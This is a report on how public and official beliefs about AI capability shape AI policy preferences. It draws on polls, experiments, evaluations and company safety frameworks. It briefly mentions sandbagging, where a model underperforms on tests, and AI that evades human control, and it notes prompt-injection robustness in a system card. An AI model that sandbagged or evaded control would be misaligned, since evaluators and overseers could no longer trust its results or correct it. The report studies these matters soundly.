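# How beliefs about AI capability shape policy preferences, and who shapes those beliefs

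## Capability beliefs and how they can reach policy

A capability belief is what a person thinks AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. A policy preference is what that person wants government to do about AI, such as require testing, set limits, pay subsidies, or do nothing. The belief is relevant to the preference because many proposals for regulating AI target particular abilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, and serve no purpose if AI lacks them. Much of the evidence about those abilities comes from the companies that build the models and would have to obey the rules.

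Suppose two legislators, Ruth and Peter, want the same things. Both would accept a regulation if it saved more than it cost, and both count a particular biological disaster as a loss of $200 billion. A bill before them would make developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, at a cost of $1 billion a year, and they agree that the tests would prevent the disaster. Ruth thinks models now on sale could guide a determined amateur through most of the work of causing it, and puts the yearly chance of disaster without the bill at 2%. Peter thinks the models add little to what a library offers, and puts the chance at 0.1%. The bill would break even at 0.5%. Ruth expects it to save $4 billion a year, so she votes for it. Peter expects it to save $200 million a year, so he votes against it. (The figures are invented.)

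A cheaper bill, one that imposes a reporting requirement, would cost $20 million a year and prevent one such disaster in five. It is worth $800 million a year by Ruth's estimate and $40 million by Peter's, so both vote for it. People who disagree about capability will disagree about a policy only when its cost lies between the amounts the two sides expect it to save.

Something like this has happened between two real groups. One, a group of forecasters, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that takes it past its present limits (AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). The other, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and expects gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. In November 2025 the two groups nonetheless published a joint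 essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which backed required transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise inside government. These measures resemble the $20 million bill. None of the essay's eleven points proposes a pause or a cap on training, where one would expect the groups' different beliefs to lead them to disagree.

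### Four beliefs that polls often mix

A pollster who asks whether people worry about AI, or want more regulation of it, gets one answer to at least four questions:

1. What can AI systems do today?
2. What will they be able to do, and when?
3. How much harm would those abilities cause?
4. Could government manage the harm?

Capability beliefs include beliefs about what AI can do now and what it will be able to do in the future. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People can agree about what AI can do now and still have very different timelines, as the two groups behind the joint essay did.

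People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about the harm it will cause. Two people may agree that a model finds software flaws better than most professionals, but one may expect criminals to gain most from it while the other expects defenders to. Believing that AI is highly capable also does not reliably lead people to favour restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, observes that governments increasingly treat AI development as a matter of economic and strategic importance. A minister who thinks AI is very powerful may want subsidies for national companies and may resist safety rules that could slow them.

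Some evidence links beliefs about government closely to policy preferences. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers help to predict which others. Respondents' judgements of whether EU regulation of AI was appropriate were consistently among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. Interest in AI and active searching for information were associated with awareness of EU rules, but not directly with support. The causal direction is less certain than the association, since someone who already wants stricter law has a reason to call the present law inadequate. The survey also asked only about existing rules, which are only part of the fourth question. People who find today's rules weak will tend to want stronger ones, while people who think government can't write good rules may want none.

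### From signal to policy and back

The route from evidence about AI to law runs roughly as follows, and its end leads back to its beginning:

signal → capability belief → policy preference → policy → what developers reveal next

A developer or outside observer sends a signal about AI capability, such as a demonstration, test score, company statement or forecast, and an audience forms a belief from it. That belief, the audience's values, and its trust in the sender and in government together produce a policy preference. Preferences influence policy, and developers who expect a policy may change what they reveal.

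Any of these steps can go wrong. Signals can leave people with poor beliefs even when they have money or results at stake. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) found that when providers know more than users about what an AI system can do, users misjudge how far to trust it and give it the wrong tasks. Voters probably find it harder to judge AI than users do, because a voter may never discover the mistake that a user would notice from a bad result.

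A belief about AI capability doesn't determine a policy preference either. Peter could accept all of Ruth's evidence and still vote no because he distrusts the agency that would run the tests. Researchers have only begun to measure how beliefs shape preferences. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, reports that little is known about how perceptions of AI's risks affect the kind of regulation people want. It also argues that as AI moves from a specialist concern into mass politics, public preferences increasingly limit which options elected officials can credibly pursue. But it finds that current approaches to governing AI often don't match those preferences, so the public's influence is at best incomplete.

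Policy can in turn affect beliefs about capability, depending on developers' incentives. If a law puts costly duties on every model above some level of ability, a developer whose model is near that level would save money by understating the model's capability, meaning that it reports or implies less than its own evidence supports. But the developer also uses its models' ability to attract customers and investors, which gives it a reason not to understate. A company could understate capability without making a false statement, for example by publishing the weaker of two results. Understating differs from sandbagging, in which a model itself performs below its ability on a test. Silence alone does not show that a company is understating, since companies have other reasons for it. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, count intellectual property, competitive advantage and security as legitimate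 reasons for secrecy about training data.

### How developers and outsiders measure and report ability

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at their time. The usual way to compare them is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches saturation when models score too high for their results to distinguish them. People can still dispute what a high-scoring model can do at work. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model could beat people on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepted that scores and usefulness differ, but disagreed about how much.

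A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and attempts a tester uses to bring out its best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reviewed a year of its own testing and acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in steps. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low.

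For this reason, a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. A model that fails a task might still complete it in a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that its scores came from one deliberately simple set-up and presents them as a conservative lower bound.

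A threshold is a level of capability, computing power or revenue above which extra duties apply to a developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a capability threshold for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another covers AI R&D acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement. Some laws instead use training compute, which is easier to measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that training compute may track ability less well than it used to, because developers can now improve results by using more computation when the model answers.

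Anthropic's policy is a safety framework, a company's published statement of which capability levels trigger which precautions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, eleven other companies followed, and the frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The companies' voluntary policies thus supplied much of the vocabulary that legislators later used, and the companies can still revise it. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

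Companies report the test results in two kinds of document. A system card gives test results and risk judgements for a single model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, Anthropic reports that the model was somewhat less robust than its predecessor against prompt injection, an attack that puts hostile instructions into material the model reads. It also reports that added safeguards closed the gap in practice. In a risk report, a company considers its models together and argues for its estimate of the overall risk. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, covering every publicly released model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic may leave trade secrets or dangerous details out of the public version, but it commits to disclosing where it has made cuts.

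An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies only a few, including the private groups METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular and the government bodies US CAISI and UK AISI. Their reviews can reveal how little evidence supports a claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

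### Who forms the beliefs, and why the developer knows more

These signals reach different groups in different ways. Voters learn about AI through products, news and conversation. Legislators hear from companies, campaigners and specialists, and seldom test models themselves. Officials in regulatory and security agencies may receive confidential reports or examine a model before release. Investors read company filings and sales figures to judge earnings prospects. Experts in universities and research groups can run their own tests, mostly on commercially available models.

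A model's developer knows more about it than any outsider does, including what data went into it, what problems appeared in training and how it scored on tests that nobody outside has read. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, as Bengio and colleagues note. Even professional evaluators mostly work with the same access as the public, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as dependent on company goodwill. Evaluators have only recently begun to get deeper access. In March 2026, METR ran what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, in which evaluators work with access similar to an employee's.

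The difference is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors examine it, whether or not its maker discloses anything. Internal use produces none of these signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. The law can make this worse, because a regulator may need to know an internal model's training compute, abilities and uses to show that a rule covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the rule applies. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to file disclosure statements before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies describe the capabilities,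 uses, safeguards and governance of internal models in public documents such as system cards and in private reports to officials.

The practical danger for governments is acting too late. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that without such reporting a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper concedes that reports would not be enough, because nobody can yet reliably translate benchmark results into a level of risk. Developers have more evidence than their audiences, but they cannot always predict what a new model will do either, and the survey of 16 staff suggests how uncertain a company can be about a model it built. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may do nothing or do harm, and waiting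 for proof may leave the public exposed.

### AI in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. AI has exceeded even a forecast that optimists and sceptics shared. Their joint essay of November 2025 expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but a year later an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan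 to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had described one of these models, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report and did not plan to release. People who judge AI by the products on sale are therefore judging weaker systems than the companies have.

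## What the public and officials think AI can do, and what they want done

About half of American adults do not use chatbots, so they judge AI with little experience of even the weaker systems on sale. The figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted between 17 and 23 February by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Of the respondents, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. The other 16% were mostly unsure.

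AI improved a great deal over the next seven months, but opinion about its pace hardly changed. From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The rise in "too slow" from 2% to 8% may reflect the answer options more than growing impatience, since Pew let people say they were unsure and almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in early May, so results differed more between pollsters than between the February and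 September polls.

### What Americans want government to do

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted between 17 February and 20 March. Asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities in both parties said too little, but the share was much higher among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (53%).

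That question prompts people to judge whoever is in office. When a Vanderbilt University poll in the same March asked whether people favoured regulating AI, the party order was reversed, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). Pew's trend data also suggest that people have the current administration in mind. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%.

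Across both parties, 67% of Pew's respondents lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI well. If Pew's and Annenberg's figures are both right, at least 32% of adults think the government has regulated AI too little and also doubt that it can regulate it well. They may still want more regulation partly because they distrust companies, since 59% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

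None of these questions mentions a possible downside of regulation. The polling firm Change Research included one when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but even on those terms more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, and most voters in that survey also wanted America to keep its lead, so they were not simply indifferent to China. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development. But few people will object to being careful, and voters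 who accept that a lead might shrink haven't agreed to any particular loss.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute advocates regulation of advanced AI, though it describes its research as independent. It has also published some of the most useful evidence on how much a poll's format affects its results. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It recruited them through opt-in web panels, whereas Annenberg and AP-NORC use panels built by random sampling.

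Three of its questions made respondents choose between two approaches:

- *No regulation* would put no new duties on AI companies and leave users responsible for any illegal activity.
- *Guardrails* would oblige companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control.
- *A ban* would make it illegal, for the time being, to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

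| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

Support for the ban falls from 63% to 21% when the alternative is guardrails instead of no regulation, although the ban is worded almost the same way both times. At least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. They apparently wanted some rule and chose the only one offered. The institute interprets the result the same way. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote the figure that suits them.

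The descriptions of the options also favor guardrails. The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the three central questions include no argument against guardrails, although the institute's report says they present regulation with the counterargument attached. The guardrails option mentions two catastrophes it would prevent and no drawbacks. Other questions in the poll do include the critics' case. When respondents read that government testing of advanced models could slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over private companies, 59% still supported testing and 23% opposed it. That support is 19 points lower than the 78% for guardrails, though some of the gap may reflect the difference between the two policies.

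The institute's highest figures come from statements that respondents could only accept, reject or say they were unsure about. One statement combined the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems with the demand that Congress ensure the risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed may have been responding mainly to one half or the other. Survey researchers have also long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them.

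Answers about who should be in charge are just as sensitive to wording. The institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, a Verasight poll of 2,840 registered voters published in April 2026, found that 43% held companies primarily responsible for AI safety, while 28% named the government and 26% an independent body. In the same poll, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly. These answers needn't conflict, because a person can hold companies responsible for safety and still want the government to set the standards.

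Polls also differ in how many people they record as having no view. Only about 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether government had done too little. In a 50-state survey from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, more than a third were uncertain how to regulate AI, although in every state more people worried about too little regulation than about too much. Some of Annenberg's 65% probably had not thought much about the subject and picked the answer that sounded prudent.

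### What people think AI can do

These polls reveal much less about what people believe AI can do. Pew Research Center came closest when it asked what technology first came to mind at the words "artificial intelligence". *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. People who picture a chatbot and people who picture a killer robot may both tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly, but mean very different things.

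Most American adults know what a chatbot is for. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 of them about AI. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% correctly picked writing and answering questions with text as what chatbots do, although 42% had never used one. Another 5% thought chatbots mainly play video games.

Detailed knowledge of AI is less common, and using AI seems to add little to it. In July 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 adults whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48% (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026), while guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would average 50%. Daily users scored 49%, yet 82% of them said they understood the basics. So a legislator who uses a chatbot every day may be more confident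 about AI than other people without being better informed.

Whether the public overestimates AI probably depends on the task. People say they are wary of its factual answers. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 76% only some of the time or hardly ever. But 51% said they used AI for research, and six in ten of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Low trust doesn't prove that people underestimate AI's accuracy, because a person can reasonably distrust a source that is usually right if its errors are hard to spot.

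People seem most likely to underestimate AI's ability to do long technical tasks. In Pew's survey, the most common use of chatbots was searching for information, at 42% of adults, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Using a chatbot to look up a recipe doesn't show people that AI agents can often do software work that would take a skilled person a day. This conclusion is an inference from how people use AI. A direct test would ask people whether current systems can do particular tasks, then compare their answers with the best models' results on those tasks.

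There is better evidence on timelines, though it comes from Sweden in 2024. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October that year, which 1,026 of a random sample of 4,046 adults completed. It asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Some 83% expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 28% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and they tended to put it more than 20 years away. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected something similar much sooner. At the time of the paper, their median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, was 2031. The two questions don't match exactly, since doing every job includes physical work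 such as fitting boilers and nursing patients, which many definitions of general intelligence don't require.

The same respondents were more likely to expect superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every human job (28%). Taken literally, these answers are odd, because a machine that outthinks people and escapes their control ought to be able to do most of their work. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of manual jobs, or found an uncontrollable machine easier to picture because they had seen one in films. People who answer survey questions about advanced AI may not have carefully considered what it could do.

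Expecting AI to be capable is also different from expecting it to do good. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Pew's research, says that 23% of the public and 73% of AI experts thought AI would change the way people work for the better within two decades. People who don't share the experts' optimism may still think AI is capable. Workers who believe AI will soon do their jobs perfectly well have the most reason to be gloomy, and 78% of respondents to Verasight's survey agreed that AI would increase unemployment.

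### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials are few, but they matter because they write the rules, and local rules can spread. Seattle's AI guidelines, for example, influenced Washington state law, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials across the United States, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, in November 2022.

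From 2022 to 2023, the share of officials who thought that AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The share of officials who expected AI to have a positive overall impact over the rest of the century fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected a negative impact rose from 35% to 55%.

The survey results can't show whether ChatGPT caused the change, because every official lived through its release and there is no unexposed group for comparison. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, since it let officials try a capable system for themselves, but other events in the same period could also have influenced them. OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft and Google launched their own chatbots, and public concern about AI's risks grew. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills during 2023, more than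 five times as many as in 2022. An official might have come to support regulation because a colleague sponsored a bill, without learning anything new about what AI could do. The average could also have moved because different kinds of officials chose to answer in the second year. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences.

Even if ChatGPT caused the shift, it may not have done so by changing beliefs about what AI can do. It also put AI in the news every day, and people may demand rules for a technology just because they have started thinking about it. Among the officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI and 30% felt adequately informed, while 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years.

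Hatz and colleagues nonetheless think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. Later Annenberg data on the public provide little support for that prediction. The center surveyed 1,241 of its respondents again in June and July 2026, after Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of these people who said that government had done too little rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1, so the true change could be zero. Over the same four months, their opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by 12.5 points. Many may never have heard of Mythos, and two-thirds already said "too little", which left less room for a jump than among officials in 2022.

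### Agreement on regulation without agreement on AI

Annenberg's spring survey also found support for regulation among people who were optimistic about AI. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Another 53% of the very positive group said government had done about the right amount, which leaves at most about 4% who thought it had done too much. Views differed less by how much people used AI. In the summer survey, 71% of those who had not used AI in the past month said government had done too little, as did 63% of the heaviest users.

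The people in Annenberg's survey who want the same policy differ in outlook and experience, so they probably also disagree a good deal about what AI can do, although Annenberg did not ask them. Among the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats consistently wanted more regulation. Together, these patterns suggest that beliefs about what AI can do may not drive support for a policy.

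Some of the most common worries don't require a belief in advanced AI. Annenberg found in the summer that 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, and 80% of the local officials favoured stricter data privacy rules. A company can misuse personal data with ordinary software. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may even want more regulation for that reason, to stop an employer or a court from relying on it.

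But capability beliefs may matter, and most polls may be unable to detect their effect. Ruth and Peter, the two imaginary legislators, both voted for the cheap reporting bill and split only over the expensive one. "Has the government done too little?" resembles the cheap bill because it mentions no cost. Beliefs about capability might better distinguish the 21% who preferred a ban to guardrails from the 66% who did not, since a ban would give up whatever good the more powerful systems could do. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the belief or the preference came first. A more direct test is to change what people believe about AI's abilities and see whether their policy preferences also change.

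## Whether changing beliefs about capability changes policy preferences

People who see more danger in AI have a strong tendency to want stricter policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers that 1,099 American adults gave to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk as average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. In the same way, they measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and support for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient machines.

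Bullock and colleagues then adjusted for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI technology. Among people alike in all these respects, one standard deviation more perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more support for a ban. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, used here to compare questions with different scales.) These associations were much stronger than those for any other variable in the model.

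None of the four statements measures how capable people think AI is. A person may think AI is dangerous because it is powerful, or because it is unreliable and companies use it anyway. Some of the correlation may also come from asking nearly the same question twice, since few people who expect AI to cause human extinction will oppose a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

The same link appears outside the United States. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did people who knew more about AI. Both associations held after adjusting for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, and trust in government and technology firms.

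Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the gap was wider among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Because the features were randomized, the result shows that putting safety first made proposals more appealing. But the experiment didn't randomize respondents' opinions of AI's risks, so it doesn't show that thinking AI risky strengthened their preference for safety.

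Among these surveys, one question in the German data behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* comes closest to measuring a belief about capability. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over and asked whether AI would produce content indistinguishable from human work. The answers accounted for 0.0% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI. But 90% of respondents wanted such requirements, so there was little variation for any belief to explain.

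The German data also show that a belief can strongly predict one policy opinion but barely predict a related one. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable accounted for 87.7% of the variation in opinions of the EU's proposed AI rules, and those opinions accounted for 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Yet the fear accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in that support. In the fitted model, 48% of the people who felt the fear most strongly called the EU rules not strict enough and 9% called them too strict, compared with 17% and 20% of those who most firmly rejected it. But 73% of the people who found the rules too strict still wanted some legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who found them not strict enough. Combining these probabilities gives support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least.

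Adjusting for more variables can't settle what causes what. Someone may want rules because they fear AI. Someone else may dislike technology companies, want rules for them, and then agree with a pollster that their products are dangerous. A general suspicion of new technology could also produce both answers, and adjustment removes only the shared causes that the survey measured. In the German network, the directions of some arrows are assumptions rather than findings, because the researchers allowed politics to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse.

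### Forecasts of when AI will take jobs

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tried to change people's beliefs about when automation would replace workers. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups of about 610 each. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text dated this change to 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, a control, read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies including a universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

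Vignettes with earlier dates generally did not make readers more worried about job loss or more supportive of basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three vignette groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but wanted the same policies. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that readers predicted automation only somewhat sooner than the control group did, and that only the 2060 vignette significantly raised worry.

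That last finding seems backwards, since a threat two years away should be more alarming than one 36 years away. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. A teacher who reads that AI could replace her by 2026 may not believe it, and so have no reason to worry.

The finding also may not mean that distant warnings worry people more than near ones. One vignette can differ significantly from the control while another narrowly fails to, even if their effects are almost the same. Showing that distant warnings worry people more would require a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups.

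Menon and Zhang's experiment tests the power of warnings more than the effect of beliefs about capability. Participants had to trust a date given by unnamed experts, and most apparently didn't. The policies also mainly concerned unemployment. Someone could become convinced that AI will soon do most office work and still oppose a basic income because of its cost, or because they think people should earn their living. Menon and Zhang did not report results on rules that require developers to test their models, though such rules depend more directly on what AI can do.

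### Seeing what AI can do

Direct experience ought to be more convincing than a forecast. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. They did three office tasks, which were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the other 537 not to.

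Haslberger and colleagues had predicted, in a preregistered plan, that using AI would make people fear for their jobs and think worse of the technology. But people in the ChatGPT group were no more worried about their jobs, and they were more likely to see AI as beneficial and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. They were also less likely to support government limits on its use. Yet they favoured more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

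The researchers suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it while others lost out, and wanted the state to help those people. Political scientists call such concern for society as a whole *sociotropic*, to distinguish it from self-interest. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not preregister it, so it needs a separate test. Apart from any change in people's opinion of ChatGPT's abilities, using it for half an hour also makes it familiar, and people may become less keen to restrict a tool they have just enjoyed using.

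*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an unpublished experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig that came closer to isolating ability. Workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

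In both experiments, people who saw AI at work changed their views on restricting it, which is some of the best evidence that beliefs about capability affect policy preferences. But a worker who watches a model do her job learns both that the model is capable and that she may be replaceable. An experiment could separate these effects by showing some workers a video of a model doing their own job and others a video of it doing another occupation's tasks equally well. If capability alone mattered, both videos would have the same effect.

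Contact with AI doesn't always change opinions. In February 2023, more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, took part in a field experiment. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a human employer had decided whether they would get a task paying $3 or one paying $1. The workers classified experts' comments, and each was randomly assigned comments predicting good effects of AI, comments predicting bad effects, or comments about the fashion industry.

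Working under an algorithm changed the quality of people's work and the time they put into it, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed whether people wanted algorithms to replace officials in making public decisions. The comments did change this preference, even among workers whose earlier views they contradicted, and the change was still present days later. However, an algorithm that hands out tasks displays very little ability, so the first result is weak evidence about how a more impressive system might affect preferences. The researchers also measured views on where government should use AI, not on how strictly it should regulate AI companies.

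### Messages about harm

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) moved beliefs about AI much further than Menon and Zhang did. In their experiment on 2,142 Americans, some read that AI reduces energy use and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, others read that its electricity consumption rivals that of whole nations, and a control group read neither. Respondents then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable text lowered it by 29.4.

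Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. On another scale from −100 to 100, where the control group averaged 41.7, the unfavourable text raised support by 5.4 points and the favourable text lowered it by 4.2. The 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant, even on the lenient one-sided test the researchers had planned. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference to beliefs or policy views.

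A politician's warning can also increase demand for government action, at least briefly. In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned respondents to read either nothing or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects on policy preferences were roughly twice as large among respondents who made few mistakes on questions about what they had read. This may be because they took the message in, but careful readers may also differ from others in other ways.

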